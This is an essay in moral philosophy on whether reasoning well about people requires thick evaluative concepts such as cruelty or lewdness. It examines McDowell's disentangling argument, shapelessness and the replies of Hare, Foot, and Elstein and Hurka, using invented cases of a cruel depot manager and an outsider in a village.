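# Does Competent Reasoning About Human Affairs Require Thick Evaluative Concepts?

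## What the question asks

Using a thick concept, such as cruelty, fairness or negligence, normally means both describing something and evaluating it. Someone who calls a remark cruel describes the remark and also holds it against the speaker. Philosophers have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century about how the description and the evaluation are related. Their disagreement bears on whether competent reasoning about human affairs requires thick concepts. Perhaps a capable reasoner, human or artificial, could do without these concepts, or keep only their descriptive part, and still predict what people will do and deal well with them.

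### One incident, told twice

Suppose Carol manages a delivery depot and Owen drives for her. Someone might briefly describe one Monday morning there by saying that Carol humiliated Owen in front of the other drivers, and that this was cruel and a betrayal of trust.

A plain account of the same morning leaves those words out. The week before, Owen had told Carol that he could barely read and had asked her not to tell anyone, and she had said she wouldn't. On Monday, with fourteen drivers in the room, she handed him a page of new loading rules and told him to read it aloud. She remembered their conversation, expected him to fail and wanted the others to see it. He got through three words in about a minute. Four drivers laughed. He went red, put the page down and left.

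The plain account contains far more information about the morning, but it has no word that groups the episode with others of its kind. "Cruel" groups what Carol did with a nurse making a patient beg for water and a boy drowning his sister's kitten, although these acts share no bodily movement and few outward circumstances. The plain account also lacks a verdict, so its readers have to work out that there is something to hold against Carol, which anyone who believes the short account already knows.

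Most readers will work it out at once because they already have the concept of cruelty. The writer had it too, and used it to select the earlier conversation and the laughter and leave out the weather. A fair test would give the raw events to a reasoner who lacked the concept, or who lacked the evaluation in it, and see how much that reasoner could still do of what other people do with the word "cruel".

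### Thick, thin and the line between evaluation and description

Thin concepts are general evaluative concepts with little descriptive content: good, bad, right, wrong, permissible, ought. If someone says only that Carol did something wrong, the hearer learns that the speaker disapproves but almost nothing about what Carol did. Thick concepts have more descriptive content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a bad act is selfish only if it gives the agent's own interests a certain priority over other people's. Thick concepts are not limited to morality. The same entry also lists shrewd, imprudent, gullible, open-minded, banal and gracious.

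The contrast between thick and thin concepts may be one of degree. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, discusses Samuel Scheffler's observation that moral theories, which supposedly deal in thin concepts, also make heavy use of notions with plenty of empirical content, such as consent, well-being and privacy. Scanlon suggests instead that thin concepts chiefly lack the rich evaluative perspective of a particular social world, and that they have little empirical content as a result. If so, a reasoner who replaced "cruel" with "wrong" throughout would lose a way of looking at conduct as well as information about it.

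The question is about concepts rather than words. If Carol's employer struck "cruel" from the staff handbook, everyone at the depot would still sort cruel acts from harmless ones. Doing without the concept would be a much larger change. The word "normally" in the definition of a thick concept leaves open whether the evaluation is part of what "cruel" means, as some philosophers hold, or merely tends to accompany the word's use, as others do.

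Evaluation is hard to define without taking sides. Non-cognitivists define it by its function, saying that evaluative words express approval, disapproval or desire, while descriptive words express beliefs. Cognitivists reply that "cruel" and "wrong" express beliefs too, which can be true or false. Equating description with fact also takes a side, because it assumes that no evaluation can state a fact, and thick concepts are among the main reasons for doubting this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* therefore separates a strong distinction, on which evaluations cannot be factual, from a weak one, on which descriptive terms are all the terms that are not evaluative. The weak distinction requires fewer assumptions and is enough for the present question. On this distinction, a non-evaluative description is one that someone can understand without any evaluative concept.

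The philosopher Frank Jackson identifies non-evaluative terms by a big list of those that people would generally put on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought". Every other term counts as evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts this approach for want of a better neutral one. The list includes "square", "gold", "beer" and "unequal in income", but not "unfairly paid". Jackson allows that the boundary may be vague, and that "honest" may have no clear place on either side of it.

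The plain account of the depot shows how soon it becomes difficult to avoid thick concepts. It says that Carol "answered that she would not" tell anyone, where most people would say that she promised. A strict writer has to avoid "promise" because Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), lists it as a thick notion, along with treachery and brutality. A stricter writer would object to "fail", which presupposes some standard for reading aloud. R. M. Hare thought that people arguing about what to do should state the facts as factually as they can, but he conceded in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that excluding every word with a possible evaluative meaning would be "well-nigh impossible".

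Kirchin (2017) argues in *Thick Evaluation* that evaluation includes more than being for or against something, and that many concepts are evaluative. Counting more concepts as evaluative leaves fewer non-evaluative terms. It then becomes easier to show that nobody can reason about people without evaluating, but only because so much counts as evaluation. The question is worth asking only where the evaluation is plain, as it is with "cruel", and where there is a serious attempt at a non-evaluative substitute to compare it with.

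Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between evaluation and description. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* contrasts A. J. Ayer, who drew it between moral and non-moral vocabulary, with Charles Stevenson and Hare, who drew it between components of a single word's meaning. On Ayer's view, a reasoner who gives up evaluation has to give up evaluative words altogether, whereas on Stevenson and Hare's view the reasoner can keep the descriptive part of a word like "cruel", which might still sort cases without the disapproval.

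### Where the label comes from

The distinction between thick and thin terms is older than those names. In his 1952 book, Hare separated "primarily" evaluative words, which philosophers now call thin terms, from "secondarily" evaluative words, which included standard thick terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare equated the two pairs of labels in 1997.

This sense of "thick" comes from Williams, who wrote in 1985 of "thicker" ethical notions that "seem to express a union of fact and value". On his account, such concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. Whether Carol was cruel depends on what she knew, what she did and what she wanted. If she was cruel, that will often give somebody a reason to act, such as a colleague who could have stepped in, although other reasons may outweigh it. "World-guided and action-guiding" does not work as a neutral definition,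 because a moral realist, who thinks there are facts about what is right, will say that thin concepts are world-guided too.

Williams seems to have borrowed his adjective from "thick description", a phrase that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined in the 1960s and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz 1973) retells Ryle's example. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking conspiratorially to a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the winker's clumsiness, and might practise it at a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. A thin description includes only that movement, while a thick description also includes what each boy is up to and the social code that makes it possible.

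Ryle and Geertz used "thick description" somewhat differently. In *A confusion of tongues*, Descombes (2002) reads Ryle as meaning a thin description with adverbial information added. Geertz thought that the anthropologist never has a thin description to start from, only the participants' conflicting interpretations. Neither required a thick description to evaluate anything, since one can say that a boy is parodying a wink without praising or blaming him.

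A reasoner who gives up thick evaluative concepts can still describe more than eyelid movements and sound waves. The plain account of the depot includes what Carol remembered, expected and wanted, and it is thick in Ryle's sense throughout. Showing that nobody can understand people from bodily movements alone would therefore not settle whether competent reasoning about them requires thick evaluative concepts.

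### What "require" and "competent" might mean

The claim that competent reasoning requires thick concepts could mean that a reasoner must be able to classify cases, track an evaluation, or share one. Classifying means sorting cases as competent users of the concept do. Tracking an evaluation means representing how some people evaluate things, whether or not one agrees with them. Sharing an evaluation means holding it oneself, so that it counts as a reason for action. A historian of duelling may accurately track the evaluations in a code of honour without sharing any of them. Conversely, a man may sincerely hate cruelty but be slow to notice it in his own family.

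There are also two kinds of competence. Predictive competence is skill in forecasting what people will do, feel, say and judge, including in new cases. Practical competence is skill in advising, judging and acting well in dealings with people. Combining these two kinds with the three senses of "require" gives six questions, and the morning at the depot includes an example of each.

| | Predictive competence | Practical competence |
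|---|---|---|
| **Classifying** | Will the drivers call it cruel, and would they still do so if Carol had forgotten the conversation? | Does it fall under the company's rule against degrading treatment? |
| **Tracking an evaluation** | Will the drivers stop confiding in Carol? | What would Carol have to apologise for? |
| **Sharing an evaluation** | Could someone who sees nothing wrong in it foresee all this? | Could that person give Owen good advice? |

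The answers may differ for classifying and prediction. Predicting which acts the drivers will call cruel is much the same as sorting acts the way they do, so the requirement holds almost by definition for that part of prediction. It is less obvious that it holds for the rest. A forecaster might use attendance records to estimate how likely Owen is to turn up on Tuesday, with no idea of what counts as cruel.

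Classifying an action can itself be the help someone needs. Scanlon reports Williams's example of an adviser who sees that a course of action would be cowardly, or a betrayal, when the person being advised had not seen it. An employer might still prefer a rule that requires no such insight, such as one forbidding managers to disclose what staff have told them in private. Carol would have kept that rule, because she handed a man a sheet of paper without disclosing anything. A better-drafted rule might cover her case, but it is unclear how many others it would miss.

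Tracking seems harder to do without, at least for putting things right. If Carol apologises for departing from the usual procedure at briefings, the drivers will probably think worse of her than before, because that is not what they hold against her. An adviser who doesn't know what they do hold against her can hardly help. It is less clear whether forecasting needs tracking. A record of how staff behaved after similar mornings might predict the drivers' silence just as well, if the forecaster could tell which mornings were similar.

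The two kinds of competence differ most in whether they require sharing the relevant values. Carol's plan depended on predicting how Owen would feel and what the room would see, and she predicted both correctly despite her disregard for him. One invented case cannot settle the general question, but it makes it hard to assume that good prediction requires good values. But an adviser who sees nothing wrong in what happened might give Owen sound advice only for as long as the job rewarded it, and might help Carol just as skillfully to choose a quieter victim. Whether that adviser is competent depends partly on what "well" means in the definition of practical competence, and "well" is itself a thin evaluative term. If acting well means acting from the right values, then practical competence requires sharing those values by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. The question stays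 open only if we can assess the advice by some other standard, such as how the people it affects fare and what they would say about it.

### Four positions

Four positions address different parts of this question, so they are not all rivals. Two contradict each other about the structure of thick concepts. The other two concern what a reasoner can do with or without those concepts.

Inseparability is the claim that a thick concept's evaluation and description are not distinct components. Its defenders often add, as John McDowell does, that nobody could reliably apply such a concept to new cases without some grasp of its evaluative point.

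Separability is the opposing claim that they are distinct components that can, at least in principle, be separated, even if no existing language has the words to do it neatly.

Understanding without sharing is the position that an outsider can learn to follow and anticipate how people use a concept without holding their evaluative outlook. Williams held this position but insisted that the outsider must grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination.

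Replacement is the position that explicit formulas, stated without cruelty, fairness or negligence, can take over the work that these concepts now do.

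## The argument that evaluation cannot be separated from description

Defenders of Inseparability rely mainly on an argument that John McDowell published in 1981. McDowell asked his readers to imagine an outsider who watches a community use an evaluative concept and then tries to use it as they do. If the concept consisted of a description plus an attitude, the outsider could follow the description and ignore the attitude. McDowell doubted that the outsider could always do this. He was writing about evaluative concepts in general, and Williams connected the argument with thick concepts. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, reports that Williams first heard the underlying idea from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot at a seminar in the 1950s.

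### Why rules run out

Two years earlier, *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) had laid the groundwork by describing a kind person as having a "reliable sensitivity" to what situations require. Such a person might see that a nervous guest needs rescuing from a conversation, and that would be her whole reason for stepping in. McDowell rejects the view that she combines a general principle about how to treat people, which contains all the evaluation, with a neutral observation about the guest. On that view, she could write the principle down, and anyone able to make the observation could then work out what kindness requires.

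McDowell thought no adult's moral outlook would fit into such principles. However carefully someone drew up the code, following it to the letter would sooner or later give a verdict she thought mistaken, even if she had not changed her mind about anything since writing it.

Kirchin illustrates this with a small child who badly wants chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder, even if it harms her teeth. There is no obvious point at which further details stop mattering. A list of the features that make acts kind only summarises the acts people have judged so far, and the next act may combine those features in a new way. Kirchin calls this "outrunning".

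Croom makes a similar argument about courage in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. If "courageous" applied to any act of strength and determination in the face of conflict, then a man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in peace would be courageous. One could also require the act to show an appropriate amount of good sense, but deciding what is appropriate is itself an evaluation.

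McDowell sees no reason to insist that people who use "kind" consistently must be following a principle that someone could write down. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Up to 1000, nothing he did distinguished him from a pupil who would go on correctly. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic we go beyond the evidence when we picture understanding as a mechanism that produces the right answers.

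### The argument in steps

In 1981, McDowell attacked the view that people use an evaluative concept by first detecting a feature that the world has anyway and then taking up an attitude towards it. He attributed this view to Hare and to J. L. Mackie, who on his reading thought that we project values onto a world that contains none.

Allan Gibbard's example of the Kumi, an imaginary tribe, fits the two-part picture well. As Croom retells it, the Kumi have a word, "gopa", for killing a member of another group in the face of danger. They observe such a killing, conclude that it is gopa, and then glory in it. A visiting anthropologist could learn to apply "gopa" perfectly by looking for such killings, without seeing anything glorious in them. McDowell asked whether every evaluative concept works like this.

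The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument in three steps, which for a thick concept come to this:

1. If the concept consists of an evaluation plus a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same cases, then someone could master its application without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could master its application without understanding its evaluative point.
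3. So the concept does not consist of an evaluation plus such a description.

Someone has mastered a concept's application when they can apply it correctly to new cases and recognise their own mistakes. The first step is plausible because the description alone would determine which cases the concept applies to, as it does with "gopa". Most of the disagreement is about whether the outsider would fail.

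*Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* quotes a passage in which McDowell describes an outsider who tries to predict how a community will use its term "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell did not expect the outsider to approve of anything. Jonathan Dancy, whom Croom quotes, said more bluntly that a person from another culture who "failed to see the evaluative point" of a thick concept could not predict its local use "on the basis of descriptive similarities alone".

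Appealing to Wittgenstein's pupil creates a problem for this argument. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, following the philosopher Gerald Lang, points out that if past use never settles future use, an outsider might fail with any concept, even one that matches a non-evaluative description exactly. Her failure would then show nothing special about evaluation. The argument is stronger without that appeal, as a claim about particular evaluative concepts.

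### An outsider learns "lewd"

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the outsider's position with "lewd", a word that describes sexual display and normally conveys disapproval of it. Suppose an outsider spends a month in a village where people use the word often. She does not know why anyone would object to sexual display and has not tried to find out. By the end of the month, she has made six entries in her notebook.

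| What happened | What the villagers said |
|---|---|
| A barber hung a calendar of naked women beside his mirror | Lewd |
| A wedding guest made a comic speech about the couple's first night | Lewd |
| Two dancers mimed sex on the bandstand to amuse the crowd | Lewd |
| A midwife showed diagrams of conception to a room of married couples | Not lewd |
| A woman posed naked for a drawing class | Not lewd |
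| A sailor and his wife kissed for a full minute on the quay | Not lewd |

Her first guess is that "lewd" applies to any public display or discussion of sex or nakedness, but that rule would include the midwife, the model and the sailor. So she adds that somebody must be doing it to entertain other people, and the revised rule fits all six entries.

The following week, the midwife gives her talk again with the same diagrams, but she lingers over one and winks at the front row. The drama society also puts on a play in which newlyweds undress each other by candlelight before a paying audience. Under the outsider's rule, the play is lewd and the talk is not, because the talk still aims to instruct. The villagers, however, think the talk is lewd and the play is not.

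She can repair the rule by adding a clause about winking and an exception for plays. But the clause will wrongly cover the drawing teacher, who winks at everybody, and the exception will wrongly exempt the bawdy farce that the drama society puts on at Christmas. Each repair handles the case that prompted it but doesn't prepare her for other cases she hasn't foreseen.

The villagers manage without a rule because they know what they have against lewdness. They think that sex deserves a certain reserve, and that some ways of showing it or talking about it degrade it. Anyone who knows this can see why the wink matters and the number of diagrams doesn't, and might guess that the tenderness of the play would excuse it. The outsider wrote down the wink, along with the time of day and the colour of the midwife's coat, but she had no reason to expect the wink to matter more than the other details.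 She has plenty of information about what happened, but no way of telling which similarities between cases matter. The villagers could explain this to her, but they would have to use words like "deserves" and "degrade", which are evaluative too.

She might listen to the explanation, see what bothers them, and then predict their verdicts well while still thinking them prudish. She would no longer be McDowell's outsider, who makes no attempt to understand.

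An invented village cannot prove that she had to fail, because six entries are a small sample and an observer with sixty thousand might find a rule that no villager could state. The argument requires that no amount of such observation would be enough, even in principle. McDowell raised this as a question, asking whether it was plausible that one could always find the matching feature. Hare thought that an outsider could predict how such a word would be used perfectly well. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* calls the result a stand-off between intuitions but places the burden of proof on Hare, because he had to defend his claim for every thick concept while his opponents need only one exception. However, one exception would tell us nothing about the other concepts, so a defender of Hare could concede that "lewd" is inseparable from evaluation and still deny that "cruel" is.

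### Shapelessness

McDowell explains the outsider's failure by suggesting that there may be nothing non-evaluative for her to find. This is shapelessness, the claim that the cases under an evaluative concept share no unifying non-evaluative similarity. Roberts describes a concept's shape as whatever its cases have in common. If shapelessness is true, all that lewd acts have in common is that they are lewd.

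This claim is much stronger than the claim that nobody can define "lewd" in neutral terms. People talked competently about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. They could not have learned this by reflecting on the meaning of "water", yet samples of water had the same composition all along. An outsider with the right instruments could have sorted water from other clear liquids without knowing what anybody wanted it for.

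Evaluative concepts might work in the same way. Mackie thought that a non-evaluative classification must underlie each evaluative term without being part of its meaning. Research might then uncover the one underlying "cruel", perhaps some combination of intention, pain and indifference that nobody has yet stated. If cruelty is shapeless, no such classification exists. Coining a neutral word for the class of cruel acts would not help either if, as McDowell suspected, nobody could learn the word "except parasitically on a mastery of the full-blown evaluative expression".

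Not every varied class is shapeless in this sense. Roberts gives the example of animals, which may have no unifying feature at the most basic level of description but still share a non-evaluative resemblance in being animals. A concept is shapeless only if the things it applies to have no such resemblance at any non-evaluative level. Kirchin observes that defenders of shapelessness rarely consider whether they mean people's limb movements, intentions or subatomic structure, and tend to assume that the claim holds for all of these. The claim is much more plausible for limb movements than for intentions. The plain account of the depot, which included what Carol remembered and wanted, came much closer to capturing her cruelty than a film of the briefing would have.

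Shapelessness is compatible with the view, which most philosophers accept, that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. If Carol was cruel to hand Owen the page and another manager was not cruel to do the same with her own driver, the two cases must differ in some other way. Perhaps the other manager didn't know that her driver couldn't read. But a difference between each cruel act and its harmless counterpart does not imply a non-evaluative similarity among all the cruel acts. In a passage that Roberts quotes, McDowell says that however long a list of such acts we made, there might be no non-evaluative way "of grouping just such items together".

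Someone could describe cruelty by listing every possible cruel act in full neutral detail. This endless list would cover exactly the right cases. According to Roberts, defenders of Inseparability have to deny that such a list amounts to a property. The outsider couldn't use it anyway, since she could complete it only if she already knew which acts to include. Descriptive Equivalence is therefore worth discussing only as a claim about descriptions that somebody could learn and apply to new cases.

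The villagers, though, must have learned their own concept from a limited number of examples. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith doubt that anyone could do this if the examples had no non-evaluative pattern. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Dancy has argued that connectionist models of the mind, which learn from examples by adjusting links between many simple units, show that it is at least possible. But if such a model can learn a shapeless concept from examples, shapelessness no longer explains why an outsider with enough examples would fail. To restore the explanation, Dancy's side would have to show that the model had also learned the concept's evaluative point.

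Roberts also accepts that if "tactful" is shapeless, two remarks could share all their own non-evaluative features while only one was tactful, because of something in the wider context. To guarantee the same verdict on both, we would have to hold fixed the non-evaluative features of the entire world. Many people will find this hard to believe.

Shapelessness would explain the outsider's failure, but so would a non-evaluative pattern too complicated for a human to spot. Roberts acknowledges that McDowell gave no proof of shapelessness, and adds that nobody has a conclusive argument against it. Kirchin defends Inseparability but does not find the argument from shapelessness decisive. He doubts that philosophers can establish shapelessness from the armchair or that empirical work will ever settle it. He claims only that, after some investigation, we would be justified in supposing that evaluative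 concepts could be shapeless.

### From Descriptive Equivalence to Inseparability

If McDowell's argument is sound, it refutes Descriptive Equivalence, the claim that every thick concept has a non-evaluative description covering exactly the same cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the argument establishes Inseparability only if Separability entails Descriptive Equivalence.

Hare's view was an ideal target for the argument that evaluation cannot be separated from description. He held that anyone who judges an act good because of certain neutral features is logically committed to judging any other act with those features good. On this view, once people have settled their evaluation, the neutral features alone determine where a word like "tactful" applies, so an outsider could tell where it applies by looking for them.

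Others who believe in separate components need not follow him. Suppose "lewd" means something like "involving sexual display, and bad because of the way it does so". This meaning has two components, and someone could understand either without the other. The description fits the drawing class and the kiss on the quay as well as the barber's calendar, and only the evaluation distinguishes the lewd cases. An outsider who understood only the description would therefore fail just as McDowell predicted. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have proposed more careful analyses in which evaluation helps to determine where a thick term applies. Roberts, who examines what Inseparability commits its defenders to, concludes that the disentangling argument does not refute such analyses.

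Adding shapelessness does not complete the argument. Kirchin notes that thin concepts seem shapeless too, since good acts are at least as varied as kind ones. A thick concept might then be shapeless only because it has a shapeless thin concept as a component, which a believer in Separability could accept.

Roberts therefore thinks that Inseparability needs the further claim that "there can be evaluation without thin evaluation". On this view, calling a remark tactful evaluates it without implying that it was good in some respect. Whether the tact was a good thing on that occasion is a separate question. Nobody can specify in advance which features make something tactful, and people have to evaluate each case as it comes. It may be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to interrupt someone rudely if that saves them from a blunder.

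This view conflicts with the common assumption that every evaluation is for or against something. Roberts admits that its defenders still need to explain what makes a concept evaluative, and suggests that they might start from the fact that people cannot settle disputes about such concepts by stipulation. The example of the outsider in the village does not support their view, because she would have had the same trouble with "lewd" whether the villagers' evaluation was of some special kind or was ordinary disapproval of certain sexual displays.

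### Putnam on fact and value

Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues more broadly that facts and values are so entangled that nobody can sharply divide statements of fact from value judgments. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, explains that Putnam traces the dichotomy from Hume to the logical positivists. Putnam links it to another positivist division, which he also rejects, between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths about the world.

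First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises one of Putnam's arguments, which concerns Rudolf Carnap's attempt to explain what a fact is by distinguishing observational terms from theoretical ones. "Cruel" plainly describes a man who beats a child, but it is neither kind of term. It is not observational, because we see the man beating the child and not his cruelty. It is not theoretical, because calling him cruel does not commit the speaker to a theory about a brain state that all cruel people share.

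This is a good argument against Carnap, but Putnam makes the same point about "irritated", which hardly anyone would count as a thick evaluative concept. The argument shows that Carnap's idea of a fact left out much of ordinary psychology, not that the evaluation in "cruel" is inseparable from the description.

Putnam also used the disentangling argument, so his case for entanglement has the same limits. Even if Inseparability is true, there might still be a distinction between fact and value. Roberts sees no reason why an error theorist, who thinks that evaluative claims are systematically false, couldn't agree that thick concepts have no separable components. Someone trying to predict the villagers can also work out what they will call lewd without deciding whether anything really is lewd.

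### What the argument would require of a reasoner

If the argument is sound, it only indirectly supports the view that competence requires tracking an evaluation. Its conclusion is that nobody can classify new cases as the users of a thick concept do without understanding what they are evaluating and why. Any task that requires classifying cases this way therefore also requires tracking the evaluation. Predicting what the villagers will call lewd is such a task, but predicting from attendance records whether Owen will turn up on Tuesday may not be, and the argument gives no reason to think it is.

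The outsider knew exactly which acts the villagers had condemned. Tracking also required her to understand their objection well enough to apply it to acts nobody had yet judged.

The argument does not support the idea that a reasoner must share the evaluation. McDowell said there need be "no difficulty" about predicting a community's judgments without sharing its admiration. Croom is less careful, and moves from understanding why people call certain acts courageous to having "to share in a perspective". *Virtue and Reason* contains a separate argument for sharing the evaluation. McDowell argues there that someone who fails to act as a virtuous person would cannot see the situation exactly as the virtuous person does, because a contrary desire clouds their view of it. This argument relies on Aristotle's demanding conception of virtue, and it concerns what it takes to be kind or brave, not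 how to predict other people's use of those words.

In the same essay, McDowell concedes that a kind person need not have the concept of kindness. She may think of each kind act simply as "the thing to do", and leave a more articulate observer to sort her acts into kind ones and fair ones. If he is right, acting well towards people requires the sensitivity that thick concepts describe, but not necessarily the concepts.

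The argument also rules out only descriptions that match a concept exactly. Roberts allows that defenders of Inseparability can accept a rough description, for instance that tact has something to do with concern for other people's feelings. The outsider's rule for "lewd" was also rough, and it classified six of the eight cases correctly. It might still serve a forecaster well if it went wrong only where the villagers disagreed. Its usefulness would be much more doubtful if it kept failing on cases that every villager found obvious, as it did with the midwife's wink.

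## The argument that it can be separated

Believers in Separability have given three replies to McDowell's claim that the outsider could not predict which acts the villagers would call lewd. R. M. Hare denied this. Elstein and Hurka, in *From thick to thin* (2009), accept it, but argue that she would fail only because she doesn't know what the villagers think good and bad, which thin concepts can express. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that failures like hers have nothing in particular to do with evaluation. He has also defended the view that people convey disapproval by using "lewd" although disapproval is not part of the word's meaning.

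### Hare's neutral remainder

On Hare's account, a word like "rude" has a descriptive meaning that determines which acts it applies to, and speakers normally also use it to condemn those acts. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) traced the commitment to judge similar acts alike to this descriptive meaning. Someone who calls one tomato red must likewise call another red if it resembles the first in the relevant respects. But Hare thought that the rule behind a moral judgement is substantive, not merely a rule about the meaning of a word.

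If Hare was right, an outsider could learn to apply the villagers' word as they do without sharing their disapproval. English rarely has a neutral equivalent for such words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare suggested that speakers could make "rude" neutral by saying it in a certain tone of voice or putting scare quotes around it.

People do use evaluative words without endorsing the evaluation. A boy might roll his eyes and tell his friend that it is "rude" to wear a cap at his grandmother's table, and the friend wouldn't think that he disapproved of caps. But to say which of his friends' other habits she would find "rude", he has to know what she minds about the cap. His tone shows that he need not share her evaluation, but not that he could sort new cases without tracking it. He could do that only if the cases had similarities that an outsider could observe without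 understanding the disapproval. Hare's argument depends on such similarities, and McDowell doubted that they always exist.

### Foot and Hare on "rude"

Hare was partly answering Philippa Foot. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), she attacked the idea that people can agree on all the facts about an act and still decide for themselves which facts count against it. She chose "rude" as her example because it plainly expresses disapproval, yet people can use it only where a certain description applies. She proposed that rude behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect. It can indicate this by convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, or naturally, as when he pushes another man out of the way.

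If someone accepts that a guest caused this kind of offence but denies that the guest was rude, Foot would ask him what behaviour would be rude. If he answers that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, and doesn't mean that this offends anybody, he is saying the word "rude" without thinking anything rude. Foot compares him to a man who says he is sitting on a pile of hay and offers as evidence that his seat has four wooden legs and a hard wooden back. Nor could he behave consistently as if slow walking were rude. He could scold his children for it, but he could not apologise for doing it himself, because he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. Foot concludes that a non-evaluative premise about offence can entail an evaluative conclusion about rudeness.

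Hare replied that the same reasoning would work for an ethnic slur. Anyone who accepted that a man was German would have to accept that he was a "Kraut", and would therefore have to despise him. Since this is absurd, Hare thought that something must be wrong with both inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of his reply that avoids slurs:

1. This dance is an overt sexual display.
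2. So it is lewd.
3. So it is bad in a certain way.

Many people accept the first line and reject the third without contradicting themselves. At most, they must accept that the dance is lewd in some neutral sense. If so, people who admit that a guest caused offence need only accept that he was rude in a neutral sense.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. The first line does not guarantee the second, since the villagers did not count a naked model or a long kiss on the quay as lewd. Both encyclopedias also point out that someone's refusal to use a word does not make the statement false. A prune is still a prune even if someone hates the word and will only say "dried plum". Both encyclopedias cite Foot for this comparison, but she wrote that refusing to call an action rude is not like refusing to call dried plums prunes, because someone might reject the whole practice of praising and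 blaming to which "polite" and "rude" belong. Arguments with such a person about rudeness, she wrote, would "not so much break down as never begin".

Foot and Hare are therefore closer than their exchange suggests. Both allow that a person could accept the facts about offence and decline to condemn anyone. Both also think that the usual criteria settle what counts as rude, which McDowell denied for evaluative concepts in general.

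But Foot's criteria give an outsider less independence than Hare wanted. Understanding "lack of respect" probably requires some idea of what it is to value a person, so the description may not be non-evaluative. Even if it is non-evaluative, the outsider would have to work out what the villagers find disrespectful before she could apply it to a new case, though she would not have to share their condemnation.

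### Building thick concepts from thin ones

Elstein and Hurka accept McDowell's main premise, that nobody can tell which acts are courageous without making some evaluations. They object that he and Williams considered only one kind of analysis, in which a description determines exactly what a word applies to and the evaluation is simply added to it. The slur "Kraut" fits this analysis, because being German determines whom it applies to. Elstein and Hurka offer two other kinds of analysis.

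The first kind uses a description that narrows the field without settling the matter. Their main example is "just", as people use it in arguments about who should get what. A distribution is just if:

1. it is good;
2. it has certain properties, which the analysis does not name, that belong to it because of the way it shares things out; and
3. those properties make any distribution that has them good.

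Suppose four villagers have caught forty boxes of fish. One thinks a just division would give them ten boxes each, while another thinks whoever worked hardest should get most. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the two share the same concept and disagree about which properties make a division good. They would be using different concepts if "just" meant "equal, and good for being so" to the first and "proportional to merit, and good for being so" to the second. The analysis still excludes some uses of the word, such as calling a division just on the ground that generous people brought it about, since that has nothing to do with how it shares out the fish. Elstein and Hurka accept that the boundary is vague in places, and see no settled answer to whether a utilitarian who calls a division just on the ground that it produces the most happiness is using the concept or dropping it.

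Jonathan Dancy objected to an earlier analysis of this type by Allan Gibbard. He argued that whatever descriptive meaning a word has, however little, could be the whole meaning of some neutral word. Elstein and Hurka can agree, but for "just", the neutral word would apply to every distribution, just or unjust. An outsider who had mastered it would know that the villagers were arguing about how to divide the fish, but not which division they would call just.

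The second kind of analysis, which Elstein and Hurka think suits the virtues and vices, places another evaluation inside the description. For cases where the reasons for taking a risk concern the good it might do, they analyse "courageous" roughly as follows. An act is courageous if:

1. it is good;
2. the agent accepts harm, or a risk of it, in order to secure goods that outweigh that harm; and
3. having this feature makes any act good.

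The first line evaluates the act, while the word "goods" in the second line evaluates the agent's aim. On this analysis, the Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because the good of preserving Greek civilisation outweighed the evil of their deaths, whereas someone who dies resisting a robber's demand for a nickel is foolhardy.

Suppose the outsider stays in the village through a stormy winter. A lifeboat crew rows out to a sinking trawler, a man rows out after his hat, and a woman rows out to recover a wooden statue of a saint swept from the harbour chapel. The villagers call the crew and the woman courageous and the man a fool. They all accepted a serious risk for the sake of something, so if the outsider ignores the evaluation in the second line, the description fits all three cases. To tell them apart, she has to know that the villagers think the statue is worth the risk and the hat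 isn't, which she can't learn by measuring the waves.

But the villagers could tell her this without using the word "courageous". If she knew what they thought good and how they ranked it, she could sort most such acts as they do. She would in effect have built the concept herself from thin parts. Elstein and Hurka's analysis therefore suggests how a reasoner might manage without ready-made thick concepts, but not how it might manage without tracking evaluations.

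They also distinguish what a community will call courageous, which depends on what its members believe is good, from what really is courageous, which depends on what is good. A forecaster only needs to know what the community will call courageous, but someone advising the woman on the quay whether to row out has to think about what really is courageous, and the villagers may be wrong about that.

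The same kind of analysis helps with cruelty, which Putnam thought nobody could analyse into separate parts. He pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel without causing obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing some evil, not necessarily pain, while either wanting it or being indifferent to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and the loss of a great talent is an evil or the deprivation of a great good. The analysis also covers Carol, who wanted Owen's humiliation, if humiliation is an evil.

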